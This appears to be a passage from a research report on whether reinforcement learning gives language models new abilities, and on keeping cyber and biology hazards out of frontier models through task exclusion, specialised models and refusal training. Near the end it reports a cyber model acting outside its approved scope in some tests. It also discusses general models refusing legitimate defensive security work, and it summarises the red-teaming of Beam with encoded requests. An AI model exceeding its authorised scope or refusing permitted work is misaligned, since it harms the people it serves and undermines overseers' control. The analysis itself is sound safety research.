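
Cai and colleagues found that training a model on a few of a stronger model's solutions before RL made a large difference. In each of three rounds, they gave the model 256 attempts at every problem, chose 20 problems at or just beyond its limit, trained it on the stronger model's solutions to those, and then ran ordinary RL. Across five models of 7 or 8 billion parameters, pass@256 rose by 9.8 points on average, whereas RL without the solutions changed it by −0.5. The solutions gave RL some successes to reinforce on problems where it would otherwise have had none. Because the method combines distillation with RL, the gain doesn't show what RL can do alone.

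Tasks that use tools may also differ from mathematics. Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, trained a 7-billion-parameter model to answer questions by searching a small set of documents. Some questions required two searches, and the model had to read the first result to know what to search for next. With 64 attempts at each of these questions, the RL-trained model solved 81 of 100 and the original model solved 77. Both models solved 84 of 100 mathematics problems, which were not part of the training.

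A difference of four questions is small. The RL-trained model gained five questions and lost one, and chance alone would produce a split at least this uneven about one time in five. It also gained five and lost one on questions with two independent searches, and the combined ten gains and two losses are harder to attribute to chance. The researchers' analysis points more towards sharpening, since they conclude that RL shifted the model towards search strategies it already used. Even so, this shift let the model solve a few questions that repeated attempts alone had not.

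*Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) identifies 13 internal features that had no measurable link to reasoning early in RL but a clear one by the end. It presents this as evidence that RL builds some reasoning behaviour from scratch. The result is suggestive, but the link may have existed early on and been too weak to measure.

### Building new skills from old ones

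Both views could be right if RL can't create the parts of a skill but can teach a model to combine them. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues for something like this. As RL makes the model more reliable at each step it can already solve, the model starts to complete chains of steps that it would almost never have completed before, so gradual improvement on the steps looks like a new ability on the full task.

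*Primitives and Paths* (Qu, 2026) describes an experiment in which Yuan and colleagues (2025) taught models functions f and g separately, without showing them any example of f(g(x)). RL then taught the models to combine the functions, and they applied what they had learned in new settings. *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (Park, Kaur and Arora, 2025) used Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. After RL, the models could handle puzzles with more numbers than those they had trained on and produce solutions with unfamiliar structures.

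Other experiments found that having the separate skills was not enough for models to learn to combine them through RL. In *Select and Improve* (2026), models trained on worked examples with two linked skills could learn through RL to handle chains of three to five. Models that had the separate skills but had seen no linked examples didn't improve at all. The paper acknowledges that this is in tension with the result of Yuan and colleagues. *OMEGA* (2025) reports a similar failure in mathematics, where RL raised accuracy above 69 per cent on many individual skills, but in almost all cases the models failed when a problem required two of the skills together. On problems that needed a new strategy, accuracy stayed near zero in most settings.

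Qu's explanation is that the outcome of RL depends on whether the model ever produces a complete solution during training. In tests on three small language models, some checkpoints could reliably carry out every step but learned nothing from RL because they never put the steps together. A modest amount of training on combined examples produced occasional successes, and RL then brought large gains. If that's right, the conflicting experiments may differ mainly in how often their models produced a complete solution before RL began.

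Similar effects appear in larger models. *Composition-RL* (2026) describes training on pairs of mathematics problems in which the answer to one is needed to solve the other. On unseen chains of three problems, a 4-billion-parameter model trained this way reached 69 per cent accuracy, compared with 40 per cent after RL on single problems. For a 30-billion-parameter model, the figures were 78 and 58 per cent. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) reports that training on combined tasks also improves the individual skills, but that practising the skills one at a time may not prepare a model to combine them.

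### A controlled experiment on all three stages

None of these studies could establish exactly what its models had learned in pretraining, because web text is too large and varied to inspect. Charlie Zhang, Graham Neubig and Xiang Yue of Carnegie Mellon University avoided this problem in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* by generating all the training data themselves. They trained 100-million-parameter models on 10 billion tokens of arithmetic word problems.

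A program generated each problem as a network of quantities linked by addition, subtraction, multiplication and division, then turned it into a story, such as one about animals in a zoo or teachers in a school. The researchers could set the number of operations and the kind of story separately. They counted an answer as correct only if every intermediate step was also right, which rules out most lucky guesses.

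Pretraining covered problems with 2 to 10 operations, and the model could solve nearly all of these given 128 attempts. It sometimes solved problems with 11 to 14 operations and almost never solved those with 15 to 20. The researchers ran RL on about 200,000 problems, with a different range of difficulty in each run.

On problems like those in pretraining, RL raised pass@1 but never pass@128, the same pattern Yue and colleagues found. On harder problems, the result depended on which problems the model trained on. RL on problems with 11 to 14 operations, at the edge of the model's ability, always raised pass@128, by up to 42 points. The gains extended to problems with 15 to 20 operations, more than the model had seen at any stage. When RL used only easy problems or only problems with 17 to 20 operations, rewards soon stopped rising, because the model had little left to learn from the easy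 problems and solved too few of the hardest ones to learn from them.

The two views may be compatible because the studies behind them test different tasks. Studies that find reinforcement learning only sharpens existing abilities mostly use school and competition mathematics, which pretraining covers heavily, while many studies that find new abilities use artificial tasks that the base model has rarely seen.

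The researchers next tested whether RL could extend a skill to an unfamiliar story setting. Before RL, the model learned problems of every difficulty in one setting but rarely or never saw the other. In the main experiment, any examples it saw from the other setting were simple problems with two operations. Follow-up experiments varied the difficulty of these early examples and how much of the RL data used the unfamiliar setting.

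| Share of unfamiliar setting in pretraining | Difficulty of those examples | Share in RL | Result in the unfamiliar setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 or 0.1% | Two operations | 50% | RL fails to transfer the skill |
| 1% | Two operations | 50% | Success up to 20 operations |
| 1% | Two operations | 0 to 1% | Little transfer |
| 1% | Two operations | 10% | Pass@128 rises by over 76 points |
| 0.1% | 2 to 20 operations | 0% | Substantial transfer |

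During RL, the model learned to solve problems from an unfamiliar setting if 1 per cent of its early training examples came from that setting, but not if 0.1 per cent or none did, even when half of the RL problems came from it. However, 0.1 per cent was enough when the early examples covered the whole range of difficulty, even if RL contained no problems from that setting. The range of difficulty therefore matters as well as the number of examples, and there is no single threshold for how much early exposure a model needs.

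The researchers also divided a fixed amount of compute between RL and mid-training on problems with 11 to 14 operations. Combining the two beat RL alone by 10.8 points on the hardest problems. Using most of the budget for RL worked best on those problems, while using a small share for RL gave the best pass@1 on problems with 11 to 14 operations. But when the researchers repeated the comparison with larger budgets in an appendix, RL alone eventually achieved the highest pass@128 on the hardest problems. Mid-training seems to give RL something to build on with less compute, so a developer with enough compute may be able to do without it.

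In the last experiment, giving partial credit for correct intermediate steps raised pass@1 by 4 to 5 points on problems with 15 to 20 operations. It also reduces the difficulty described at the start of this section, since a model that never finishes a task can still earn rewards for getting further.

### What arithmetic leaves open

A frontier model is thousands of times larger than these arithmetic models, which had a vocabulary of 2,200 tokens and could solve only one kind of problem. It also trains on text in which subjects overlap, so a frontier model that had seen nothing about a hazardous subject would still have learned a lot about related ones. That might help it more than stories about zoos helped a small model with stories about schools. But the unfamiliar arithmetic setting differed from the familiar one mainly in its nouns and required no new facts, whereas much of the hazard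 in biology comes from facts that a model can't work out by recombining steps.

The percentages are the least certain part. In a corpus of 10 billion tokens, 1 per cent is 100 million tokens and 0.1 per cent is 10 million. The experiment can't show whether the share or the amount matters, because the corpus size was the same throughout. The difference is large for a model trained on trillions of tokens. In a corpus of 2 trillion, for example, 1 per cent is 20 billion tokens, 200 times the amount in the experiment.

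Work from 2026 supports the general pattern. Qu, whose experiments are the closest follow-up, also found that RL needs some successful attempts to start from. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) reports that RL raised a 1-billion-parameter model's score on school mathematics from about 2 to 18 per cent after only 4 billion tokens of pretraining. Some runs at that early stage did not improve at all, as one would expect if a few lucky successes determine whether RL starts to work. On harder problems, the composition of the pretraining data affected RL results more than model size did. However, the evidence for the exposure figures of 0.1 and 1 per cent still comes only from the original arithmetic models.

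### Consequences for hazardous capability

Even if the sharpening view is right and RL never teaches a model anything new, RL could still turn a harmless model into a dangerous one, because many harmful projects consist of a long series of steps. If a model completes each of 20 steps with probability 0.70 and can't recover from an error, it completes the whole task less than 0.1 per cent of the time (0.70^20). If RL raises the reliability of each step to 0.95 without teaching the model any new steps, the model completes the task about 36 per cent of the time, roughly 450 times as often.

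In real tasks, a model can recover from some mistakes. If the model with 0.70 reliability could notice each failure and retry that step once, its chance of completing each step would rise to 0.91 and its chance of finishing the task to about 15 per cent. Learning to notice and correct mistakes could therefore matter as much as making fewer of them, and RL can reward both.

How much sharpening adds to the danger also depends on how easily an attacker can repeat and check attempts. With 1,000 attempts, even the unreliable model would finish the 20-step task about 55 per cent of the time. An attacker who can run many attempts on a private copy of some software, and see at once which one worked, may get by with an unreliable model. Someone who needs weeks of laboratory work to test each answer can't get by with one, and an intruder on a live network may get only one attempt before the defenders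 respond. In both cases, the reliability that RL adds could determine whether the model is useful at all.

Testing the base model repeatedly could give a developer some warning. In Yue and colleagues' experiment, the base model's pass@256 on held-out problems was 69 per cent, and no amount of RL they tried brought pass@1 near that level. A developer could treat pass@256 on a test of hazardous capability as a rough upper estimate of what RL will make reliable. That estimate would be too low wherever RL builds a skill from parts, so Qu proposes also testing the component skills separately. A model that can carry out every step but never the whole task would then count as a warning sign, since it might need only a few worked examples to complete the task.

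A model failing every attempt at a test is also weak evidence that RL won't find the solution. Reflection's RL run for Beam had over 100 million attempts at nearly one million tasks, or about 100 per task. A single task with a success rate of 1 in 10,000 would probably yield no successes. But 1,000 similar tasks with the same success rate would yield about ten, and what the model learned from those could help it solve the rest.

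The exposure experiment suggests that data filtering has an extra benefit. If RL can't build a skill in a subject the model has hardly seen, then filtering data in the earlier stages would limit what the model can learn during RL, as well as what it knows beforehand. This is an inference from arithmetic problems, and *Deep Ignorance* doesn't test it because its filtered models had no RL.

The benefit would also require a filter that lets almost nothing through. Suppose a subject made up 2 per cent of Beam's 23.8 trillion pretraining tokens and a filter removed 98 per cent of it, about the best rate in the *Deep Ignorance* tests. The remainder would be 0.04 per cent of the data, below the 0.1 per cent that was too little in the main arithmetic experiment, but it would still be about 9.5 billion tokens, nearly as much text as the arithmetic models were trained on in all of pretraining. If the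 amount matters more than the share, that could be enough. If the missed documents included complete worked examples, even less might be enough, as it was in the follow-up experiment.

A direct test would run the same RL on pairs of models trained with and without a filter, then compare their pass@k at large k on a harmless proxy subject. It should include versions with known amounts of leakage, and one in which the model gets a few worked solutions before RL. Cai and colleagues needed only 20 solutions per round, which suggests that a few worked solutions could undo much of the filter's benefit.

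The inference is less useful for cyber offence, because developers can't filter out ordinary code and would have to rely on leaving attack tasks out of RL. The failures in *OMEGA* and *Select and Improve* give some reason to think this could work, since practice on separate skills often didn't teach models to combine them. But ordinary software engineering also trains a model to carry out long chains of dependent steps, and a model that has learned this from harmless tasks may need very little else to carry out attacks.

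## Leaving hazardous tasks out of reinforcement learning

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it released only to vetted partners. Epoch AI describes it as a big jump in the ability to write exploits, programs that use a software flaw to make a computer do something its owner doesn't want. Anthropic says this ability followed from general gains in coding and autonomy. The model did improve at ordinary programming. It scored 77.8 per cent on SWE-bench Pro, a test of fixing problems in real software, compared with 53.4 for Claude Opus 4.6, according to a breakdown of its system card by the blogger harshitrathod (2026).

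Task exclusion means leaving a hazardous kind of task out of RL. If Anthropic is right, it can't fully keep attack skills out of a model that trains on ordinary coding, though it might still keep some of them out. The main test case is Claude Opus 5, which Anthropic says it did not deliberately train on cyber tasks. Opus 5 is well behind the restricted Mythos 5 at exploiting flaws, but it is hard to establish whether exclusion caused that difference.

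### Which tasks go and which stay

An RL environment for cyber offence might contain a program with a known flaw and reward a working exploit. Another might simulate a company's network and reward the model for reaching a particular machine. Software can check both results, which makes these tasks as convenient for RL as mathematics problems. Under task exclusion, a developer drops such environments but keeps those for fixing bugs, writing tests, using a command line and working on long software projects, which a coding model needs.

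The remaining tasks cover much of what an attacker does. To find a flaw, a model has to read unfamiliar code and work out which input would break it, which it can learn from debugging. To exploit the flaw, it has to try something, read the error, revise the attempt and keep track of what it has learned over hundreds of steps. Ordinary programming teaches most of these skills too, but it rarely requires turning a crash into control over the program while getting past modern protections. Excluding hazardous tasks would therefore probably have little effect on a model's ability to find flaws and more on its ability to exploit them.

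Hazardous security tasks overlap with defensive ones. Programmers often start fixing a security flaw by reproducing it, which is also the first step in writing an exploit. Training a model on security repairs therefore gives it some practice at attacks, but leaving them out may make its code less secure. Anthropic says it did not "deliberately" train on the hazardous tasks, which leaves room for some of this overlap, and its system card for Opus 5 does not list the environments it used.

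Attack skills have risen quickly alongside general ones. In capture-the-flag exercises, contestants break into practice systems to find a hidden piece of text. GPT-5 scored 27 per cent on one such exercise in August 2025, and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max scored 76 per cent three months later, according to Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025). OpenAI linked the rise to models working longer on their own. According to The Decoder, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, took a similar view after testing GPT-5.5. It sees attack skills increasingly emerging as a by-product of better autonomy and programming.

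These scores are consistent with transfer, but they would also rise if developers were adding cyber tasks to RL. AISI can observe a finished model's behavior, but it can't tell from the scores alone which training tasks produced that behavior.

### From Opus 4.7 to Opus 5

Anthropic went further than exclusion with Opus 4.7, also released in April 2026. Help Net Security's *Anthropic releases Claude Opus 4.7 with automated cybersecurity safeguards* reports that during training the company "experimented with efforts to differentially reduce" the model's cyber capabilities, meaning it tried to lower them while leaving other capabilities alone. That could have involved dropping tasks, penalising the skill directly, or both.

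In *Opus 4.7 Part 1*, the blogger thezvi reads the system card as showing that Opus 4.7 was better than Opus 4.6 overall but only similar at cyber tasks. This result would be expected if the effort to reduce cyber capability had partly worked. But cyber scores don't rise by the same amount with every release, and nobody outside Anthropic can tell how much the effort achieved without a version of Opus 4.7 trained in the usual way.

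It didn't remove the ability. Opus 4.7 solved 48.6 per cent of AISI's expert-level cyber tasks, compared with 52.4 per cent for GPT-5.4 and 68.6 per cent for Mythos Preview, according to figures relayed by the blog monkfrom.earth.

Cyber ability rose again with the next release, Opus 4.8. In the system card, Anthropic describes the model without safeguards as somewhat more capable than Opus 4.7 on most cyber tests but still substantially behind Mythos Preview. Anthropic also says it did not optimise the smaller Claude Sonnet 5 for cyber tasks.

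### How Anthropic tested Opus 5

Anthropic compared Opus 5 with Opus 4.8 and Mythos 5 on five cyber tests, with its production safeguards switched off.

**ExploitBench** uses 41 recent flaws in V8, the part of Chrome that runs JavaScript. The model receives a vulnerable copy of V8 and the patch that fixes it, then tries to build an exploit with V8's main protections still on. The test divides the work into 16 steps, from reaching the faulty code to running any code the attacker chooses. Each model had five attempts per flaw. Anthropic ran the test with and without an automatic prompt to continue if the model stopped early.

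OSS-Fuzz, an internal Anthropic test named after a Google project, covers about 830 starting points in 228 open-source projects. The model has to find a flaw without being told where to look, then get as far as it can towards an exploit. Causing a memory-safety crash earns 0.2, and taking control of what the program does next earns 1.0.

The **Firefox 147** test gives a model crashes that Opus 4.6 had already found in that version of the browser, and which Mozilla has since fixed. The model chooses a promising crash and tries to develop an exploit that copies a secret file. It gets half marks for controlling a register, a small store inside the processor. The target is Firefox's JavaScript engine without the sandbox and other defences of the full browser, so a successful exploit would not be enough to take over a user's computer.

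**CyScenarioBench**, from the security company Irregular, tests whether a model can plan and carry out an entire multi-stage attack on a simulated network. The network has monitoring and simulated employees, and the model has to recover when something goes wrong. Anthropic used nine of the benchmark's challenges.

| Test and measure | Opus 4.8 | Opus 5 | Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench, average steps completed (of 16), with prompts to continue | 5.56 | 10.14 | 10.80 |
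| ExploitBench, complete exploits in both settings | 2 | 99 | 132 |
| OSS-Fuzz, targets with any success | 38.5% | 79.4% | 80% |
| OSS-Fuzz, complete exploits | 0 | 4 | 13 |
| Firefox 147, attempts with at least partial success | 68.8% | 87.2% | 90.0% |
| Firefox 147, complete exploits | 8.8% | 52.4% | 88.4% |
| CyScenarioBench, challenges solved | 24.4% | 33.7% | 47.0% |

The fifth test, **ExploitGym**, has 869 real flaws in open-source programs, V8 and the Linux kernel. The model receives an input that triggers the flaw and has two or six hours to turn it into an exploit. Anthropic reports that Opus 5 improved substantially on Opus 4.8 and approached Mythos 5's performance with the two-hour limit. It makes no such claim for the six-hour limit. One weakness of Anthropic's version is that each model judged whether its own exploits had used the intended flaw.

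### A gap in exploitation

OSS-Fuzz provides the clearest evidence that the two models are about equally good at finding flaws. The counts of complete exploits, 4 and 13 out of 830 targets, are less conclusive because both are so small. If the models were equally good at exploitation, a split at least this uneven would happen by chance about one time in 20.

The Firefox result is much harder to explain by chance. When Opus 5 achieved at least partial success, it completed the exploit 60 per cent of the time, compared with 98 per cent for Mythos 5 and 13 per cent for Opus 4.8. The model is given the crashes at the start, so the test mostly measures what it can do with them, though Anthropic also takes the result as evidence that Opus 5 nearly matches Mythos 5 at finding flaws.

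The gap varies a lot between tests. Opus 5 produced 31 per cent as many complete exploits as Mythos 5 on OSS-Fuzz, 59 per cent as many on Firefox and 75 per cent as many on ExploitBench. Someone who saw only the ExploitBench result would probably call the models similar.

Opus 5 produced 99 complete exploits on ExploitBench, up from 2 for Opus 4.8 and 33 fewer than Mythos 5. On CyScenarioBench, however, its score was closer to Opus 4.8's than to Mythos 5's. Sonnet 5 produced no complete exploits on ExploitBench, although Anthropic says it did not optimise either Sonnet 5 or Opus 5 for cyber work. General ability seems to matter enough that a developer can't expect leaving hazardous tasks out of training to hold exploit-writing at a fixed level from one model to the next.

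Anthropic didn't rely only on leaving hazardous tasks out of training. Because Opus 5 approaches Mythos 5 in some cases, the company also gave it cyber safeguards like those of Claude Fable 5, its most capable model on general release at the time. These block exploit development for ordinary users. The main difference is that Opus 5's safeguards let everyone look for flaws in source code, which Anthropic considers more useful to defenders than to attackers.

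### AISI found little difference in network attacks

In the main outside test of Opus 5, AISI ran early checkpoints on three cyber ranges, which are simulated networks where an attacker has to link many steps together. Each attempt could use up to 100 million tokens.

On "The Last Ones", a simulated company network, Opus 5 completed the whole attack in 8 of 10 attempts, which AISI considered comparable to Mythos 5 and Mythos Preview. OpenAI reports 7 of 10 for GPT-5.6 Sol and 2 of 10 for GPT-5.5. "Doing Life" is a similar network with basic defences such as antivirus software on every machine. No model has completed it, but Opus 5 once reached step 22 of 23, one further than either Mythos model, although its average was lower. On "Cooling Tower", an industrial control system, Opus 5 got further on average than Mythos 5 but not as far as Mythos Preview, the only model to finish.

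AISI concluded that the three models are similarly capable of attacking small, weakly defended company networks once inside. This may be because the ranges contain outdated software, reused passwords and configuration errors, which an attacker has to find and combine correctly. That depends more on patience and planning than on specialised exploit-writing. If so, exclusion has the least effect on the kind of attack AISI tested.

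CyScenarioBench complicates that explanation because it also tests multi-stage attacks, yet Opus 5 scored well below Mythos 5 on it. The difference could come from its more elaborate scenarios or from the small number of challenges. AISI's ranges also have important limits, since no one responds to the intruder and the model doesn't have to choose a target or break in.

### Biology offers a partial comparison

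Anthropic describes no similar exclusion for biology, where Opus 5 did about as well as Mythos 5 on automated tests. On a test of virology questions with images, Opus 5 scored 0.59, compared with 0.56 for Mythos 5 and 0.47 for Opus 4.8. In another test, the models had to work out what made RNA sequences score well on an unnamed measurement and then design better ones. Opus 5 again did about as well as Mythos 5, and both beat three quarters of the 57 human specialists who had taken the test.

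Opus 5 and Mythos 5 performed similarly in biology but differed at exploiting software, where Anthropic had held back training. They also scored almost the same on a general capability index that Anthropic calculates from many benchmarks, with 162.1 for Opus 5 and 161.3 for Mythos 5. Both comparisons suggest that excluding hazardous tasks from training caused the gap in exploits.

A longer biology task suggests the opposite. Anthropic gave each model 24 hours and $10,000 to design 30 proteins that would bind to one muscle-regulating protein but not to a nearly identical related one. Mythos 5 delivered all 30, ranked and checked. An early version of Opus 5 tried twice. It delivered 17 unranked designs the first time and nothing the second, when it produced no output for the last eight hours. Both times it got stuck checking its own work.

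This was a small experiment with an unfinished model, but Anthropic treats it as evidence of a more general weakness at long, open-ended work, and relies on it when judging that Opus 5 is less useful than Mythos 5 for developing novel weapons. Exploit-writing is also long work with many dead ends, so the same weakness, rather than the exclusion of hazardous tasks from training, could explain some of the gap in exploits.

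### Did exclusion cause the gap?

Reports on Opus 5 often assume that leaving offensive cyber tasks out of training made the model worse at writing exploits. According to SecurityWeek, Anthropic presents this weakness as a deliberate result of avoiding those tasks. The blogger thezvi, in *Claude Opus 5*, attributes it only partly to the missing training.

The main problem with the causal claim is Anthropic's account of Mythos Preview. If general gains were enough to make Mythos Preview skilled at exploits, a lack of cyber training isn't the obvious reason Opus 5 is less skilled. Mythos 5 doesn't resolve this, because Anthropic puts it only modestly above Mythos Preview on tests such as exploit development. Leaving out cyber tasks can explain the gap only if the Mythos models had relevant training that Opus 5 didn't, and Anthropic hasn't described any. Otherwise, the cause must be something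 more general that the Mythos models have and Anthropic's capability index doesn't measure well.

Size is one possible explanation. Anthropic doesn't publish the size of its models, but it sells Opus 5 at half the price of Fable 5, which suggests that Opus 5 may be smaller. A larger model might track more details of a complicated program at once, which could matter more for an exploit than for the benchmarks that make up most of a general index.

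Willingness might also affect the exploit test results. Anthropic found that Opus 5 cooperates with misuse less than any other model it tested. Turning off a model's external filters doesn't remove refusals it learned in training. If Opus 5 sometimes stopped before the last, most obviously harmful step, it would look less skilled than it is. Anthropic reports no refusal counts for the exploit tests, so outsiders can't rule this out.

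Anthropic reports that the next Mythos model, Mythos 5.1, also substantially outperforms Opus 5 on almost all of the company's cyber tests, including ExploitBench, OSS-Fuzz, Firefox 147 and ExploitGym. This confirms that Opus 5 is behind, but the two models could still differ in all the ways just described. Nearly all the evidence for the gap comes from Anthropic, and the only detailed outside test found the models similar, though on a different kind of task.

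A controlled experiment would start two copies of a model from the same checkpoint, as the *KletterMix* project did for mid-training data. One copy would practise attack tasks during RL. The other would train with the same compute on ordinary coding tasks of similar length and difficulty, so that it got as much practice at long projects. The developer would repeat both runs several times, because even identical recipes produce somewhat different models.

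Testers would then remove refusals from both copies and measure bug finding, exploit-writing and network attacks separately. They should allow many attempts as well as one, since exclusion might make a skill less reliable without removing it. A third copy trained without security repairs would show how much those repairs contribute to each skill, and ordinary coding tests would show how much coding ability is lost without them. Finally, testers would give the copies trained without the excluded tasks a little attack training and measure how quickly they caught up. If they needed only a few examples, exclusion would offer little protection against anyone able to continue the training.

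A small model wouldn't work for this experiment because it couldn't write exploits even with attack practice. A large developer could save money by splitting the run near the end, but that would test only the effect of removing attack practice late in the run.

### Models that OpenAI trained for cyber work

OpenAI, by contrast, trained GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model released in February 2026, to find software vulnerabilities. It has since made a series of specialised models for vetted defenders. Comparing each of these with its general-purpose counterpart gives some idea of what cyber training adds.

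A preview of GPT-5.5-Cyber in May scored 81.9 per cent on CyberGym, a test of reproducing known flaws, barely above the ordinary GPT-5.5's 81.8, according to SoftwareReviews' *GPT-5.5-Cyber*. The full version scored 85.6 per cent on CyberGym and 39.5 per cent on ExploitGym, where GPT-5.5 had scored 25.95, according to Neowin's *OpenAI's new GPT-5.5-Cyber tops Claude Mythos 5 in vulnerability benchmark*. It improved on GPT-5.5 by under four points at reproducing flaws but more than 13 at exploiting them. This would be expected if ordinary coding teaches most of the skill of reproducing flaws and less of the skill of exploiting them, though CyberGym scores were also already high, which left less room for improvement.

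The next pair gave less consistent results. OpenAI built GPT-5.6-Cyber on GPT-5.6 Sol and trained it for tasks like finding unknown flaws and chaining exploits together. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports that it beat Sol on ExploitGym and on an internal test of finding and rating new flaws. But it did worse on a test that also scores the written report, which OpenAI attributes to shorter and less detailed reports. Sol also scored higher on ExploitBench, the harder exploit test, under the standard 300-turn limit, though the gap narrowed when OpenAI allowed 600 turns.

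This is the closest published comparison to the experiment described above, because OpenAI built one model from the other. But OpenAI added cyber training to a finished model that may already have had some, whereas exclusion would leave such training out from the start. A small gain from the added training therefore doesn't show that any earlier training had little effect.

Refusals also distort these comparisons. GPT-5.6-Cyber complied with 95 per cent of requests for advanced security work, such as exploit chains. Sol complied with 1.5 per cent, or 2 per cent when OpenAI removed the filters around it. A refused task scores nothing, so a specialised model can gain many points just by refusing less often. Sol still leads on ExploitBench, so refusal rates don't determine every result.

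OpenAI released the newest specialised model, GPT-6 Cyber, in November 2026. According to OpenAI figures reported in ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Cyber To Find And Fix Security Flaws* (2026), it scored 48.5 per cent on ExploitGym, up from 32.1 per cent for GPT-5.6-Cyber. GPT-5.5-Cyber's score of 39.5 per cent isn't comparable because OpenAI later changed its version of the test. GPT-6 Cyber also wrote working exploits for 948 flaws in the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system. GPT-5.6 Sol did so for 166 with the same testing system, but this comparison doesn't separate the effect of specialised training from that of a newer generation of models.

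GPT-6 Astra is the better comparison because it is the general-purpose model of the same generation. On a new test of finding flaws in websites, GPT-6 Cyber found 40.3 per cent and Astra found 32 per cent. On another test, RemoteExploitBench, GPT-6 Cyber completed 95 per cent of the tasks and Astra refused them all, so the result doesn't measure Astra's skill. OpenAI, which produced all these results, claims that GPT-6 Cyber does better on most cyber tasks even when Astra doesn't refuse, according to The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers* (2026).

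Astra had already improved substantially on the previous general-purpose model, GPT-5.6 Sol. Irregular, which tested Astra in cooperation with OpenAI, reports in *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* that it solved 86 of 226 challenges involving real systems, while Sol solved 34, a gain of about 150 per cent in one generation. GPT-6 Cyber's lead over Astra on the website test was about 26 per cent. The tests differ, so the percentages are only roughly comparable, but they suggest that specialised training adds less than a new generation of general-purpose models does.

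OpenAI's capability thresholds lead to the same conclusion. OpenAI rated both GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6-Cyber "High" for cyber capability, and its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) gives even the cheaper GPT-5.6 models, Terra and Luna, that rating. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra then became the company's first model to reach the next level, "Critical". OpenAI says a model at this level, given suitable tools and access, can find unknown flaws in many well-defended systems and develop new attacks on them without a human directing each step. GPT-6 Cyber received the same rating two months after Astra.

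Leaving out the specialised training would therefore not have kept either generation below its threshold. This doesn't prove that excluding cyber tasks from RL would fail, because OpenAI hasn't said that it excluded them from Astra's, and a model that developers call general-purpose may still have practised many attacks.

### What exclusion costs defenders

Security teams also write exploits, to prove that a flaw is serious and to decide which of several hundred flaws to fix first. MindFort, which sells security testing, points out that Opus 5 can report that a bug in a customer's code looks real but can't prove that an attacker could use it against the running application. Anthropic's filters cause some of that limitation, since Opus 5 wrote 131 Firefox exploits when Anthropic switched the filters off.

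Defenders can apply for fuller access through Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program, which removes blocks for work such as vulnerability research. Companies can also apply to have blocks removed for penetration testing, in which a team attacks its own systems to find weaknesses. But if leaving hazardous tasks out of reinforcement learning has made Opus 5 worse at exploits, changing its filters will not restore the skill, and a vetted user who needs it would have to use another model.

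Anthropic gave selected partners access to Mythos Preview, and OpenAI runs a programme called Daybreak with two levels of access. Daybreak Blue provides general-purpose models with fewer restrictions, and Daybreak Red provides specialised models. The difference between 2 and 95 per cent compliance shows why some defenders need Daybreak Red. A manager at the security company SpecterOps said that GPT-5.6-Cyber took less than a day to finish work that earlier models hadn't resolved after weeks of occasional effort, though OpenAI chose which customers' comments to publish.

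This arrangement works best for people who can get through the vetting. OpenAI checks identities, monitors use and requires individual users to have hardware security keys. The Indian Express' *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with ‘Critical’ cybersecurity rating* reports that OpenAI released the model to selected Daybreak Red customers first, with the rest to follow over several weeks. Some researchers complain that the limits on Daybreak Blue put them at a disadvantage against attackers who use open-weight models without guardrails. A volunteer who maintains widely used software may need an exploit-writing model as much as a large company does, but have less time to apply for access.

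OpenAI has tried to reach more defenders indirectly. According to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026), firms such as IBM, Cisco and CrowdStrike can build the models into their own security products and services. A small business could then benefit from the models without direct access to them.

A specialised model can also do damage while working for an authorised user. In OpenAI's tests without special instructions, GPT-5.6-Cyber went outside the approved scope in 5.51 per cent of tests, or about one in 18, compared with about one in 1,400 for GPT-6 Cyber. Offering defenders a separate model limits how many people can use the hazardous capability, but the developer still has to keep that model from attacking systems outside the approved scope.

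## Late training that suppresses, removes or separates an ability

Once a model has learned something hazardous, a developer can train it to withhold the ability, try to erase the ability from the weights, or gather it in one part of the network and delete that part before release. These options differ most in what happens when someone trains the model again. A developer can add refusals very late, but other people can remove them just as easily. Erasure often looks more thorough on tests than it is. The most durable forms of separation have to begin in pretraining, so they are poorly suited to a hazard that appears late.

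### Training a model to refuse

Refusal training makes approved replies more likely, which changes when a model helps. In a variant called safe completion, approved replies also include partial answers, which might explain the general science but leave out details that would help someone build a weapon. Both methods train what the model writes, so the underlying knowledge may remain.

Reflection's "alignment expert", the separate safety version of Beam, is a recent example. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report*, it started from the same pretrained checkpoint as the capability version but had its own fine-tuning and RL.

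To make the fine-tuning examples, Reflection gave a model its written safety policy and a request, and had the model write several answers with reasoning. A judge model discarded answers that helped with harmful requests or refused harmless ones. Another model then rewrote the reasoning so that it didn't sound like a recital of the policy. Reflection left the policy out of the prompt during training, so Beam had to learn to reason about safety without seeing the rules. Reflection also attacked each trial version of the model and added the successful attacks to the next round of examples. Safety examples made up 1.6 per cent of the fine-tuning data for the safety version.

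During RL, Reflection used five harmful requests for every harmless one. A judge model rewarded refusing or redirecting the harmful requests and answering the harmless ones. Without the harmless requests, the model could have earned the maximum reward by refusing everything. When an attacker had disguised a request, for example by encoding it, the judge also received the original intent.

Compared with the fine-tuned version, RL raised refusal of harmful requests by 8.3 per cent but lowered compliance with harmless ones by 10.5 per cent. Reflection then merged the two versions by distillation, in which a student model learns to match a teacher's predictions. The merge lost about half the gain in refusals but recovered nearly all the lost compliance. A developer that tested only the safety version would therefore have overestimated how often the released model refuses harmful requests.

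Beam kept its knowledge of biology through the safety training. The finished model scored 52 per cent on a text-only test of practical virology, on which human experts scored 21.1 per cent. On a test of research-level biology, it refused 4.9 per cent of the questions, and excluding those raised its score only from 37.9 to 39.8 per cent. Reflection gives no scores from before the safety training, but these are far too high for a model that had lost that knowledge.

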